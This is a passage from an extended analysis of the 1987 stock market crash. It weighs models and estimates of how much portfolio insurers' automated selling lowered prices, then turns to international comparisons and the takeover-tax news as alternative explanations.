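Gennotte and Leland (1989) begin *Market Liquidity, Hedging and Crashes* with the puzzle in the table's first row. In traditional models, they write, a relatively small amount of selling could not cause so large a fall. Their model drops the assumption that investors know what shares are worth. Some investors have private information about the value, and the rest have to infer it from the price. When the price falls, the uninformed investors cannot tell whether informed investors have received bad news or hedgers are following a selling rule.

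The consequence for the loop is easiest to see in a simplified form. Suppose investors attribute nine-tenths of any fall to bad news. After the price drops by 10 per cent, they lower their estimate of what the shares are worth by 9 per cent, and see a bargain of only about 1 per cent. They buy a tenth of what they would have bought if they had known that the fall meant nothing. In general, if investors attribute a fraction b of a fall to news, the elasticity drops from η to (1 − b)η, and

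g = (m − 1)A / [(1 − b)ηM].

With η equal to 1 and b equal to 0.9, the gain in the example rises from 0.07 to 0.68, even though the amount of insurance has not changed. Potential buyers hold back because of a reasonable guess about why others are selling.

The model also explains why a price might fall suddenly instead of gradually. Normally, demand rises as the price falls. But with enough hidden hedging, there is a range of prices in which a lower price reduces demand, because hedgers sell more and uninformed investors grow more pessimistic. The total demand curve then bends backwards, as Krause's lecture diagrams in *Hedging and market crashes* show. Demand can match supply at a high price and also at a much lower one, but prices between the two are unstable. As the news gets slightly worse, the higher of these two prices gradually falls and then disappears, and the market drops straight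 to the lower one. If the market is already close to that point, a tiny piece of news can cause the drop, which would explain why nobody found news on 19 October big enough to account for the fall.

In the paper's best-known calculation, as reported by Jacobs (1997) in *Sons of Portfolio Insurance*, insured assets amounting to 5 per cent of the market can set off a 30 per cent decline if other investors are completely unaware of the insurers' intentions. If they are fully informed, the decline is 1 per cent. Jacobs accepts the calculation even though he was a long-standing critic of portfolio insurance and Leland was one of its inventors. The result also supports Leland's side, since it attributes the danger to secrecy and not to hedging.

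The 30 per cent figure shows what is possible under one set of assumptions, and the real market differed from them in two ways. First, formal insurance may have covered less than 5 per cent of the market. The $75 billion in the example above is only 3.4 per cent. Second, nobody in October 1987 was completely unaware of portfolio insurance, which was well advertised, and traders were trying to guess what the insurers would do next. But even traders who knew that insurers were selling could not tell how much of a particular wave of orders came from them, so the truth probably lies between the two extremes.

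Shiller's survey of investors just after the crash complicates the first point. Of the institutions that replied, 5.5 per cent said they used portfolio insurance, but 10.2 per cent had a stop-loss policy, a plan to sell after prices had fallen by a certain amount. So did 10.1 per cent of wealthy individuals. These percentages count investors, not money, so they cannot go straight into the formula, but they suggest that A should include more than the formal programmes. Shiller himself concluded that the growth of insurance before the crash overstates how much new selling it brought, because he thought many insured funds would have sold after a fall anyway, as cautious investors always had.

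### Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer: the price had been too high

The misunderstanding may have begun before the crash, while prices were rising. Funds with portfolio insurance buy after a rise. With the multiplier and holdings in the example, they would need to buy $15 billion of stock after a 10 per cent rise, unless they were already fully invested. Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer (1992), in *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987*, ask what happens if other traders underestimate how many of these purchases are automatic.

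"Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987" uses a 1985 framework by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, in which traders place orders one after another without revealing whether they have private information. A purchase is more likely to come from someone with good news than from someone with bad news, so each purchase raises the price. If traders underestimate the extent of portfolio insurance, they take the insurers' purchases as stronger evidence of good news than they are, and the price rises above what it would be if everybody knew how much insurance there was. As trading continues, traders learn the true amount and reconsider the earlier purchases, so the price falls.

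Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $80 or $120, so its price is $100. Traders believe that 40 per cent of orders come from people who know the true value and that the rest are random, with purchases and sales equally likely. The chance that the next order is a purchase is then 70 per cent if the share is worth $120 and 30 per cent if it is worth $80. After one purchase, the probability of the high value rises to 70 per cent and the price to $108. After a second, the probability is about 84 per cent and the price about $114. Traders then learn that both buyers were insured funds, which would have bought whatever the share was worth. Because the purchases contained no information about the share's value, the price falls 12 per cent, back to $100, although nothing bad has happened to the company.

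In Gennotte and Leland's model, prices were too low after the crash because investors mistook automatic selling for bad news, whereas in Jacklin and colleagues' model, prices were too high before it. Gennotte and Leland's explanation implies that prices should have recovered once investors knew how much of October's selling had been automatic, but an earlier overvaluation gives no reason for a recovery. The Dow's weak performance through December fits Jacklin and colleagues' account better, although it fits any theory in which investors changed their minds about what shares were worth equally well.

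Their result gives the direction of the error but not its size in 1987. The explanation can account for much of the crash only if insured funds bought heavily during that year's rise and others failed to notice. The Task Force found that many funds did buy more shares because they had insurance, which supports the first condition. But those purchases were one-off decisions by managers, not the automatic buying that the formula prescribes.

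### Why other models find a small effect

*Portfolio Insurance and Financial Market Equilibrium* (Brennan and Schwartz, 1989) adds portfolio insurance to a standard model of the market and finds that it barely raises volatility. The paper compares a market where a single rational investor sets all prices with one where that investor owns only part of the wealth and the rest belongs to someone who follows a portfolio insurance strategy. Prices are about 2 per cent more volatile when 5 per cent of the market is insured, and about 5 per cent more volatile when 10 per cent is insured.

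These ratios come from Frey and Stremme's *Market Volatility and Feedback Effects from Dynamic Hedging*, which also explains why they are so low. The rational investor in Brennan and Schwartz's model cares only about what the shares will be worth at a fixed final date. A fall in today's price does not change this investor's view of that final value, so the shares look like a bargain whenever hedging pushes the price down. Frey and Stremme instead assume that ordinary traders look only one period ahead and expect a price that has fallen to stay low. Under this assumption, the same amounts of insurance raise volatility to 1.09 and 1.19 times its normal level.

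Their formula for this ratio is a version of the loop formula. If hedgers' target holdings fall by a fraction h of all shares for each unit fall in price, and other investors hold a fraction k of all shares, volatility is multiplied by

1 / (1 − h/k).

The term h/k is the loop gain. Ordinary traders in this model keep a fixed sum of money in shares, so they hold 1 per cent more shares when the price falls by 1 per cent. This elasticity of one explains why the results resemble the first row of the table. The same formula gives Brennan and Schwartz's ratios only if buyers are more than three times as responsive.

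The amount of money insured is an incomplete measure of the danger, because the amplification also depends on how similar the hedgers are. Frey and Stremme vary the floors and end dates of the hedges while keeping the total at 10 per cent of the market. Volatility rises from 20 per cent to at most 23.8 per cent when the floors and dates are spread out, but reaches 36.6 per cent when they are closely bunched. Hedgers with the same floor and end date make their largest adjustments together, while those with different floors make them at different prices.

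None of this refutes the theories of a crash. Frey and Stremme assume that total demand keeps rising as the price falls, which means a loop gain below one. They say this assumption rules out jumps of the kind Gennotte and Leland describe. Their results show how much ordinary volatility a weak loop adds, but they cannot show whether the loop was weak in October 1987.

### Insurers against rebalancers

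A market can become violent when investors simply follow rules, even without confusion about the news, as in a simulation by Kim and Markowitz (1989). *Simulating Security Markets in Dynamic and Equilibrium Modes* (Jacobs, Levy and Markowitz, 2010) describes every investor in that simulation as either a portfolio insurer or a rebalancer. Rebalancers tend to buy as prices fall and sell as they rise. Investors act at different times and their trades determine prices, so the market need not settle at an equilibrium. Kim and Markowitz found that the market's behaviour changed radically with the proportions of the two groups.

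A possible reason comes from the loop formula, in which m − 1 is −0.4 for an investor who always keeps 60 per cent of a portfolio in shares. Such an investor buys shares worth 0.4 per cent of their shareholding for each 1 per cent fall in prices. Insurers in the example sell $1.5 billion of shares for each 1 per cent fall, so rebalancers of this kind would have to own $375 billion of shares, a sixth of the market, to buy them all. Other buyers have to buy the rest if these rebalancers own less, and the two groups together dampen a fall if they own more.

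Timing matters as well, because an investor who rebalances once a quarter does nothing in a crash that lasts four days. Simulations can include such delays, which the formula leaves out. Jacobs and Levy's *Portfolio Insurance, Portfolio Theory, Market Simulation, and Risks of Portfolio Leverage* describes a later simulator in which a relatively small proportion of investors who follow price trends can overwhelm those who buy what looks cheap. Prices can also explode if traders do not base their bids and offers on existing market prices. These results show that mechanical rules are enough to destabilise a simulated market, but not what proportion of portfolio insurers would destabilise a real one, because the proportion needed in a simulation depends on how the programmer lets prices respond to orders.

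### Would it help to announce the sales in advance?

If the trouble is that nobody knows who is selling and why, portfolio insurers could announce their trades in advance, which traders call sunshine trading. An insurer has no private information to protect, so it loses little by revealing its plans. Before the crash, the brokerage Kidder Peabody was already trying this for Leland O'Brien Rubinstein. A broker would announce that a large futures order was coming, wait for a fixed time, and then auction it on the trading floor. Exchange rules against arranging trades beforehand prevented Kidder from announcing its orders fully.

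Grossman wanted to go further and publish what investors would do at prices the market had not yet reached. Anyone could then see, for example, how many shares would be for sale if the index dropped by 1 per cent, and arrange the money to buy them in time. He rejected compulsory disclosure because it would also expose investors who had paid for research and discourage such research. He also foresaw a difficulty on the futures floor, where a broker who failed to carry out an announced order could always claim that trading had been too hectic.

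Later theory gives the idea some support. Jacobs reports that Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer found in a 1991 model that announcements attract speculators to the market when sellers need them, and that larger announced orders attract proportionally more. Cespa and Vives (2023) reach a similar conclusion about information on order flow, meaning who is buying and selling, and how much. Traders who can see this information can supply liquidity themselves, so the market as a whole can bear more risk.

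October 1987 was a less encouraging test. The Task Force believed, on mixed evidence, that traders sold ahead of the insurers. If so, knowledge of the coming sales attracted sellers as well as buyers. Critics of sunshine trading likewise objected that it would help such front-runners.

Traders in October also had less information than an announcement would have given them. They could guess the size of the backlog, but they did not know which orders came from insurers or when the selling would end. Selling first is most profitable for the few who have guessed correctly. A public announcement gives everyone the same information, and investors waiting to buy then compete away some of the front-runners' profit, provided enough of them have money. In the formula, an announcement reduces b, the fraction of a fall that investors attribute to bad news, but it does not change the insurers' required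 sales and cannot quickly raise an elasticity that is low because buyers lack cash. On the Monday morning, the overdue insurance sales were far larger than New York's specialists could have bought. Announcing the full amount an hour before the opening might have frightened as many buyers as it reassured.

Advance notice is therefore more likely to work when it comes weeks ahead and describes what the insurers will do at each price. The strongest version is a binding contract of the kind Robert Ferguson and John O'Brien proposed not long after the crash, in which buyers promise to purchase futures from insurers at set prices if the market falls to set levels. An insurer with such a contract does not need to find a buyer during the crash. Steve Wunsch, who had proposed sunshine trading, put a milder version into practice in 1992 with the Arizona Stock Exchange, an electronic market where institutions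 saw one another's orders for an hour before a computer matched them at a single price. But it dealt in individual stocks and participants could change their orders until the close, so it did not test whether buyers would turn up for a huge automatic sale in a panic.

Grossman's other remedy was to trade real options, because their prices show publicly how much demand there is for protection. Exchanges introduced longer and more flexible index options after 1987. In 1992, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein launched a fund that split the returns on shares and safe assets into separately traded parts, one of which worked like a three-year put. The firm had hoped for $2 billion but received commitments of $1 billion, and it did not renew the fund after three years, an outcome Jacobs blames on the fund's complexity.

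Even a successful options market would not necessarily remove the selling. A bank that sells a put promises to pay if the market falls, and it may protect itself by selling shares as the market falls. Frey and Stremme treat such a bank as their typical hedger. The bank then follows the selling rule in place of the pension fund, unless it can transfer the risk to investors who are willing to bear the loss.

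## Was the automated selling large enough to explain the fall?

On 19 October 1987 portfolio insurers sold futures and shares equal to about 0.2 per cent of all US shares, and the market fell by more than a fifth. Leland and Rubinstein (1988), in *Comments on the Market Crash*, doubted that such small sales could have had such a large effect. If selling 0.2 per cent of the market lowers prices by 20 per cent, the demand elasticity is 0.01, which they called "virtually zero". Investors would then buy only one extra share for every 10,000 they held when prices fell by 1 per cent, even though the market had a reputation for being easy to trade in.

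Merton Miller, who had chaired the CME's committee on the crash, raised the same objection in a 1991 book. He wrote that no study supported the idea that prices had to fall by about 30 per cent for investors to absorb 1 to 2 per cent more shares. His numbers imply an elasticity of demand between 0.03 and 0.07. But according to *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, he also acknowledged in the book that people believed "with some justification" that the portfolio insurers' sales had overwhelmed the market makers.

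The two sides broadly agree on how much the insurers sold. The total over the whole episode was $13.75 billion, or 0.63 per cent of the $2.2 trillion value of all New York-listed shares. They disagree about how much that selling moved prices. Leland and Rubinstein wrote that anyone who blames a few large sellers must "strongly reject the standard model" of markets. They also called for new models that recognise how few investors are available to buy at any one time.

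### Why economists expected almost no effect

In the standard model, the discount buyers demand depends on the risk they take. Investors who hold the whole stock market for a year earn perhaps 5 to 7 per cent more than they would on safe assets. Someone who buys a small fraction of the market and holds it for a few days bears far less risk, so a tiny discount should be enough. Models of this kind imply a price elasticity of demand of roughly 10 to 20.

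Measurements of individual stocks also suggested a small effect. When a company joins the S&P 500, for example, index funds have to buy its shares, and researchers can estimate the elasticity of demand by comparing these purchases with the rise in price. A 2002 survey by Wurgler and Zhuravskaya lists elasticities between 1 and 3,000. Even at the lowest elasticity, the insurers' sales would have lowered prices by only 0.63 per cent.

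The Brady Commission reasoned this way about the crash of 1929. It estimated that investors who had bought on credit could have sold at most 8 per cent of the market. If those sales had caused the 28 per cent fall, the elasticity would have been 0.3, which the commission considered "beyond the bound of reasonable estimates". For portfolio insurers' sales to have caused the entire fall in 1987, the elasticity would have to have been 0.02, one-fifteenth of that.

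### Why the same share of volume can weigh more in a busier market

In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) accept the higher price impacts that researchers have measured when institutions trade individual stocks, but dispute how others extend such measurements to the whole market. They argue that selling 5 per cent of a day's volume moves the price more in a busy market than in a quiet one, whereas traders commonly assume that it does not.

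They measure trading in bets. A bet is one independent decision to buy or sell a significant amount, however many orders it takes to carry out. A new bet arrives about every four minutes in their benchmark stock, which trades $40 million a day and would rank near the bottom of the S&P 500, and about every second in the US market as a whole. With so many independent bets across the market, purchases and sales nearly cancel out. By their estimates, the typical gap between purchases and sales is 38 per cent of a day's volume in the benchmark stock, but only 2.55 per cent in the whole market. A sale of 5 per cent of a day's volume is therefore about twice the usual gap for the whole market, though it would be unremarkable in the benchmark stock.

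Two assumptions, which they call market microstructure invariance, turn this idea into a formula. Let γ (gamma) be the number of bets per day, B the average bet in dollars, and σ (sigma) the daily volatility. Trading activity W is daily dollar volume times volatility, so

W = γ × B × σ.

The first assumption is that an average bet carries the same risk in every market if one measures the risk over the time between two bets. Volatility grows with the square root of time, so this risk is

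Bσ / √γ = C,

where C is the same for all markets. Combining the two equations gives γ = (W/C)^(2/3). In Kyle and Obizhaeva's example, the whole market has 6,750 times the benchmark stock's dollar volume and half its volatility, so W is 3,375 times as large. Bets then arrive 225 times as often, and in this sense "business time" passes 225 times faster.

They also assume that a bet's price impact, measured against the price's normal movement between two bets, depends only on the bet's size relative to the average bet. The same share of a day's volume contains 225 times as many average bets in the whole market as in the stock. But bets in the market also arrive 225 times as often, so the price's normal movement between bets is 15 times smaller relative to daily volatility. If impact is proportional to size, the sale's impact relative to daily volatility is therefore 225/15, or 15 times, as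 large. Since the market is half as volatile as the stock, its price falls 7.5 times as far. Selling a quarter of a day's volume lowers the stock by 1.25 per cent and the whole market by about 9.4 per cent.

### The calculation for 1987

Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula for the price impact of a sale is

impact = 0.0005 × (daily volume / $40m)^(1/3) × (volatility / 2%)^(4/3) × S,

where S is the sale as a percentage of a normal day's volume. For large sales they convert the result into a percentage fall by compounding, as 1 − e^(−impact).

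The coefficient 0.0005 means that selling 1 per cent of a day's volume in the benchmark stock lowers its price by 0.05 per cent. The estimate comes from more than 400,000 orders in US stocks between 2001 and 2005. These orders arose when institutions moved money from one fund manager to another, and a specialist firm sold the old manager's stocks and bought the ones the new manager wanted. Such orders are useful because they do not respond to that day's price changes. The standard error is about 7 per cent of the estimate.

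For 1987 they treat shares and futures as one market, as the Brady Commission did. In the month before the crash, average daily volume was $10.37 billion in S&P 500 futures and $10.20 billion in New York shares, and daily volatility was 1.35 per cent. Portfolio insurers sold $10.48 billion of futures and $3.27 billion of shares, or 67 per cent of a normal day's combined volume. After converting the volume to 2005 dollars, the formula gives

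0.0005 × 9.25 × 0.59 × 67 ≈ 0.18,

which corresponds to a predicted fall of 16.8 per cent. The actual fall was 32 per cent.

The published calculation contains two small inconsistencies. The printed equation shows a coefficient of 5.78 (in units of 0.0001), which would give 19.1 per cent, but the 16.8 per cent figure requires the paper's stated estimate of 5.00. The paper also says the sales cover the four trading days from 15 to 20 October, but its futures total matches the Task Force's daily figures only if it includes Wednesday 14 October.

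The choice of data matters more. Measuring volume and volatility over longer periods before the crash cuts the prediction to as little as 11.9 per cent. Subtracting what the insurers bought lowers it further, to between 9.7 and 13.8 per cent. For New York shares alone, the lowest estimate is 9.1 per cent.

The predicted fall could also be larger than 17 per cent, because it depends heavily on how volatile traders expected the market to be. After Friday's record fall in points, they probably expected larger swings than the previous month's average. Doubling the assumed volatility to 2.7 per cent would raise the predicted fall to 37 per cent, which is more than the market fell in the crash.

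Kyle and Obizhaeva conclude that their result is consistent with a "dominant role" for the insurers, which is a strong phrase for a central estimate of about half the fall. They suggest that the news of 14 October, the breakdown of arbitrage and the speed of the selling explain the rest. The paper discloses that Kyle had worked on the Brady Commission's staff. He was therefore defending a conclusion he had helped to reach, but Leland, Rubinstein and Miller were no more neutral.

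The disagreement about price impact predates the crash. In July 1987 Leland told a House subcommittee that a 100-point fall in the Dow, then about 4 per cent, might require insurers to sell $4 billion. He expected them to spread the sales over two or three days, with the sales making up only 3 to 4 per cent of trading in shares and derivatives. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula implies that those sales would have lowered prices by almost another 4 per cent, so the loop gain would have been just under one.

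### How the formula does in other crashes

Kyle and Obizhaeva apply the same formula and coefficient to four other crashes for which the amount sold later became public. The last column shows their predictions if impact instead grows with the square root of a sale's size.

| Crash | Amount sold | Share of a normal day's volume | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Square-root prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
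| Last week of October 1929 | $1.18 billion | 265% | 46.4% | 25% | 3.9% |
| October 1987, portfolio insurers | $13.75 billion | 67% | 16.8% | 32% | 1.3% |
| 22 October 1987, George Soros | $310 million | 2.3% | 6.3% | 22% | 1.6% |
| January 2008, Société Générale | €50 billion | 28% | 10.8% | 9.4% | 0.7% |
| May 2010, "flash crash" | $4.37 billion | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The best match is from January 2008, when the French bank Société Générale sold index futures that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had bought without authorisation. The bank argued that its trades did little damage because they made up no more than 8 per cent of turnover on any one exchange. The formula implies that 8 per cent is a lot in such a busy market. But share prices were falling around the world that week, so some of the 9.4 per cent fall probably had other causes.

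In 1929 the sellers were investors who had bought shares on credit and had to repay their loans. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the fall was smaller than predicted because a group of New York bankers raised about $750 million to buy shares, and the New York Federal Reserve encouraged banks to take over the loans. These steps spread the selling over several weeks. But the formula is even less accurate over the last three months of the year. It predicts a fall of 68 to 90 per cent, and the market fell by 34 per cent.

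They also suggest that buyers' money in 1929 was divided among many separate groups, each trading a single stock. If the market had behaved like 125 equal, separate markets, impact would have been five times smaller, and the prediction for the last week of October would drop from 46 to about 12 per cent. The formula gives no independent way to decide where one market ends and another begins.

The model underestimates the falls most when the selling took minutes. Around the opening on 22 October 1987, a seller whom the press identified as Soros placed two orders for 1,200 futures contracts each. Futures fell by 22 per cent, compared with a predicted 6.3 per cent, and were back at the previous day's level about two hours later. Even that prediction assumes the extreme volatility of the preceding month. With volatility from the preceding year, it would be 1.7 per cent. In 2010 a fund sold in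 20 minutes what would normally have taken hours to sell. Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that selling so quickly causes a temporary fall in addition to the lasting one.

The actual falls range from about half the predicted size to eight times as large, and each miss has a different explanation. The sample also includes only crashes. Kyle and Obizhaeva themselves estimate that sales as large as those of Soros and the 2010 fund happen several times a year, usually without causing a crash. A fairer test would include the sales that caused no crash.

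### Does impact grow in a straight line?

The formula assumes that doubling a sale doubles its impact. Most measurements of institutional orders instead support the square-root law, which Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, writes as

impact = Y × σ × √(Q/V).

Q is the size of the order, V is the volume traded in the same period, and Y is a constant near one, about 0.5 for US stocks. If Y is one, an order for 1 per cent of a day's volume moves the price by about a tenth of its daily volatility. An order a hundred times larger moves the price only ten times as far.

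The evidence for this law has grown since Kyle and Obizhaeva's paper. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024) uses eight years of data from every account trading liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and finds the same square-root relationship across stocks. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) uses the same data and finds that impact does not depend on how long an order takes to complete. If that also holds in a panic, the speed of the selling is a less likely explanation for the formula's errors.

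The square-root law predicts that the insurers' sales would cause a fall of only about 1.3 per cent, and three other models fitted to institutional trades predict between 1 and 2 per cent. Kyle and Obizhaeva report these figures themselves and acknowledge that their explanation of the crash depends on the straight-line model. In their earlier work on the 400,000 orders, the square-root model fitted individual stocks somewhat better overall, but the straight-line model did slightly better for the largest 1 per cent of bets in the most active stocks.

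A straight line also makes more theoretical sense for lasting effects. If a square-root impact were permanent, a trader could profit just by buying in many small orders, each of which raises the price a lot for its size, and then selling everything in one large order, which lowers the price relatively little. In Bouchaud's theory, the square-root part of the impact mostly fades over days or weeks, while investors gradually adjust their idea of a fair price to the market price. The remaining impact is smaller and proportional to the amount sold.

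Applying either method to 1987 means extrapolating beyond the data that support it. Bouchaud limits the square-root law to orders that are small relative to the volume traded, in normal conditions, and says that evidence outside that range is scarce. The insurers sold two-thirds of a normal day's volume. By Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, business time in that market ran about 66 times faster than in the benchmark stock, so the sale was equivalent to about 44 days' volume in that stock, whereas the orders used to estimate the coefficient averaged 4 per cent of one day's volume.

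The square-root law also does not specify what counts as one order. In its simplest form (Y = 1), it implies a fall of 1.1 per cent if all the insurers' sales were a single order, and 11 per cent if they were 100 equal orders whose effects added up. The second figure would be lower if each effect partly faded before the next order arrived. Researchers measured the law on orders from one trader among many unrelated ones, so their results provide little evidence about a group of funds that all sell for the same reason.

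*Are trading invariants really invariant?* (2019) tests the claim that C is the same everywhere, using bets in about 3,000 US stocks. The predicted relationship between trading activity and the number of bets holds, but C differs from stock to stock, though much less after an adjustment for trading costs. This has a moderate effect on the 1987 estimate, because the price formula uses only the cube root of C. If C were eight times larger for the whole market than for the benchmark stock, the predicted fall would be 9 per cent instead of 17.

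### Estimates for the whole market

*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) avoids extrapolating from individual stocks. It estimates from US data that moving $1 into the stock market raises its total value by about $5. The demand elasticity is the inverse of this multiplier, or about 0.2.

They attribute the low elasticity to institutions that have to keep a roughly fixed fraction of their money in stocks. A fund that rebalances to keep 80 per cent in stocks buys only 0.2 per cent more shares when prices fall by 1 per cent. If such funds own most of the market, few investors are free to buy much more when prices drop. Investors can easily replace one stock with another, but they have no close substitute for the whole market, so its elasticity should be lower than a single stock's.

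With a multiplier of 5, selling 0.63 per cent of the market in 1987 would have lowered prices by about 3 per cent. That is fifty times what the standard models imply, but only a tenth of the actual fall.

Measuring the multiplier is difficult because prices and purchases affect each other. Gabaix and Koijen rely on the fact that a few large groups, such as households and mutual funds, own most shares. When one group buys more than the others for reasons of its own, they can use that purchase to estimate how prices respond to demand. *Granular Instrumental Variables* (Hahn, He and colleagues, 2026) re-estimates the multiplier with a method that needs fewer groups. With all twelve groups in the data, the estimates are 5.1 for 1993–2018 and 4.5 for 1988–2025, close to the original result. But a statistical test rejects the assumption that all twelve respond to prices in the same way. The six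 largest groups, which hold over 97 per cent of the shares, pass the test and give multipliers of 8.7 and 9.4. Those figures would raise the predicted fall in 1987 to between 5 and 6 per cent.

The most serious recent criticism applies to all of these estimates. *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* (van Binsbergen, David and Opp, 2025) argues that common methods produce elasticities that are wrong by orders of magnitude and sometimes have the wrong sign. The problem arises when a price change is lasting or predictable. Suppose a share's price rises 5 per cent and investors expect it to stay 5 per cent higher. Their expected percentage return from then on has not changed, so they have little reason to sell. A researcher who sees them hold on may wrongly conclude that they hardly respond to prices. The criticism makes the newer elasticities less certain, but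 it does not restore the case for the old ones of one or more.

Even an accurate multiplier from quarterly data might be too low for a crash, because buyers have only hours to find cash instead of months.

### Why a correct impact figure would not settle the matter

All these calculations treat the insurers' sales as a disturbance from outside the market, like a pension fund's decision to change managers. But the insurers sold because prices had already fallen, and they would have done so even if their sales had no effect on prices. The argument that their sales deepened the fall therefore depends on price impacts measured elsewhere, which is why the dispute over the right formula matters so much.

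If the central estimate of 16.8 per cent is right, removing the insurers' sales leaves a fall of about 18 per cent, but the fall without portfolio insurance could have been larger or smaller. As Shiller argued, some insured funds would have sold anyway, so 16.8 per cent overstates the technique's effect. But the $13.75 billion leaves out funds that stayed away because they expected more insurance selling, and traders who sold ahead of it. Including their effect would raise the estimate.

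Every sale has a buyer, so the size of the disturbance depends on whose trades one counts. On the Monday, mutual funds sold more shares than the insurers did. If the formula included them and other anxious sellers, its estimate could match or exceed the actual fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva single out the insurers because the insurers' trades followed a known rule and so formed one decision. That choice is reasonable, but it does not show that the other sellers mattered less.

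The slow recovery is evidence against the automated selling having had a large effect on prices. Kyle and Obizhaeva expect crashes caused by large bets to be short-lived, but at the end of 1987 the Dow was still far below its level before the crash. In Gabaix and Koijen's theory, the effect can last longer because prices stay low until someone moves money back into shares, but the theory also implies a much smaller effect.

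### How much of the fall the insurers could have caused

The table converts each approach's result to the fall in price for each 1 per cent of the market that insurers sold.

| Approach | Price fall per 1% of the market sold | Predicted fall in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | 0.05–0.1% | less than 0.1% |
| Elasticity of one | 1% | 0.6% |
| Square-root law and similar models | about 2–3% | 1–2% |
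| Whole-market multiplier, twelve groups | about 5% | about 3% |
| Whole-market multiplier, six largest groups | about 9% | 5–6% |
| Straight-line formula with business time | 19–27% | 9.7–16.8% |
| Needed to explain the entire fall | 51% | 32% |

Estimates from actual trades and flows put the effect of the selling at about 1 to 17 per cent, or from a thirtieth to about half of the 32 per cent fall. The low end is the least convincing because it treats simultaneous panic selling by many funds as one ordinary order. The high end relies on an extrapolation that has been wrong about other crashes by a factor of two or more. An effect of 3 to 17 per cent is a reasonable reading, but there is no good basis for choosing a point within that range. Leland and Rubinstein were right that their critics needed an implausibly low elasticity to blame the insurers for the whole fall, but the elasticities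 that they and Miller considered normal now look far too high for the market as a whole.

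## What else could explain the crash?

Even if the insurers' sales lowered prices by 17 per cent, about half of the 32 per cent fall needs another explanation. In *Stock Market Crashes*, Peter Fortune (1993) still called the cascade of insurance sales and index arbitrage perhaps the most widely held explanation of the crash. By then, other economists had proposed causes that did not involve automated selling, and some had looked for the cascade in the price records without finding it.

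### Markets fell all over the world

In October 1987 share prices fell by more than 20 per cent in 19 of the 23 national markets compared in *The International Crash of October 1987* (Roll, 1988). The US fall was the fifth-smallest in local currency and the eleventh-smallest in a common currency. If automated selling in New York and Chicago had been the main cause, the US would probably have been among the worst hit.

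Roll then used regressions to test which market features were associated with larger falls. When he tested each feature separately, computer-directed trading, official specialists, price limits and margin requirements were associated with smaller falls. Continuous auctions, in which shares trade throughout the day instead of at set times, were associated with larger ones. Several of these features, including price limits and margin requirements, were no longer statistically significant when he tested them together.

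A country's beta predicted its fall far better than any of these features. Beta measures how far a country's shares usually move when a world index moves by 1 per cent. Roll estimated it from monthly returns from the start of 1981 to September 1987. A market with a beta of 1.5 would tend to lose 30 per cent when the world index lost 20 per cent. Roll concluded that each country's fall in October could have been its normal response to a worldwide movement.

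This explains why some countries' markets fell further than others, but not why the world index fell, and the US is a large part of that index. If portfolio insurers had pushed US prices down and investors elsewhere had followed in their usual proportions, the regression would have looked much the same. The monthly totals also make the US fall look relatively small, because markets outside the US and Canada kept falling until the end of October, in some cases by as much again as on the 19th. Computer-directed trading is also a much broader category than portfolio insurance.

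Roll (1989), in *Price volatility, international market links, and their implications for regulatory policies*, argued that the similarity of the falls in different countries casts doubt on explanations from events in a single country. On Monday 19 October, Asian markets outside Japan fell first, followed by several in Europe, then North America and finally Japan. This order is weak evidence about whether the crash spread from the US, because it largely reflects when markets opened. Asian markets had closed for the week before New York opened on Friday, so Monday morning was their first chance to react to New York's 5 per cent fall that day.

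Mitchell and Netter (1989), in *Triggering the 1987 Stock-Market Crash*, compared the S&P 500 with a size-weighted index of 22 other markets over the last three trading days before the crash.

| Change in share prices | Wed 14 October | Thu 15 October | Fri 16 October | Three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (S&P 500) | −2.95% | −2.33% | −5.16% | −10.44% |
| Other markets, in local currency | +0.29% | −1.24% | −0.40% | −1.34% |
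| Other markets, in US dollars | +0.84% | −0.77% | −0.67% | −0.60% |

Roll pointed to significant falls in France, Spain and the Netherlands on the Wednesday, but these countries made up only 8 per cent of the index outside the US. Friday's figures exaggerate the contrast between the US and other markets, because many foreign markets had closed before most of New York's fall. The first two days are better evidence, because other markets had all of Friday to respond to them. US shares had lost about 5 per cent by Thursday evening, but other markets ended the week down by little more than 1 per cent.

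The decline seems to have begun in the US and spread. In *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash*, Shiller, Konya and Tsutsui asked Japanese institutional investors what had been on their minds during the crash. The drop in US share prices ranked first, and other American news mattered more to them than Japanese news.

The falls in foreign markets are evidence against the idea that a crash of this size requires automated selling. Santoni (1988), in *The October Crash*, points out that program trading hardly existed abroad. Yet between 16 and 23 October the British market fell by 22 per cent, the German and Japanese markets by 12 and the French by 10, compared with 13 per cent in the US. Portfolio insurance could still have caused a crash that spread from the US. But investors abroad sold after bad news from New York without needing a formula, so many American investors would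 probably have done the same.

### Was there enough news?

Mitchell and Netter suggest that the proposed tax on takeovers triggered the crash. Under the bill, buyers could have deducted no more than $5 million a year in interest on debt used to buy a majority of a company's shares, and none if the takeover was hostile. Mitchell and Netter tested the idea on five days when investors could first trade on news about the bill. The last column of the table shows returns for 15 to 17 companies that were takeover targets at the time, minus the returns predicted by their usual relationship with the S&P 500.

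| Trading day | News since the previous close | S&P 500 | Takeover targets, after the market's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Democrats on the House tax committee agree on the proposal | −2.95% | −1.43% |
| 16 October | The full committee approves it | −5.16% | −5.25% |
| 29 October | The committee's chairman hints that he is flexible | +4.93% | +5.00% |
| 30 October | He says formally that he may compromise | +2.87% | +4.39% |
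| 16 December | Negotiators drop most of the proposal, just before noon | +2.17% | +1.79% |

Speculators who specialise in takeovers reacted in the same direction. The New York Stock Exchange gave Mitchell and Netter daily trading data for 20 such firms. In the first half of October the firms bought $1.28 of shares for every dollar they sold, but on the 14th they bought 69 cents' worth. After the crash the figure averaged 46 cents until the chairman's first hint, when it rose to 98 cents.

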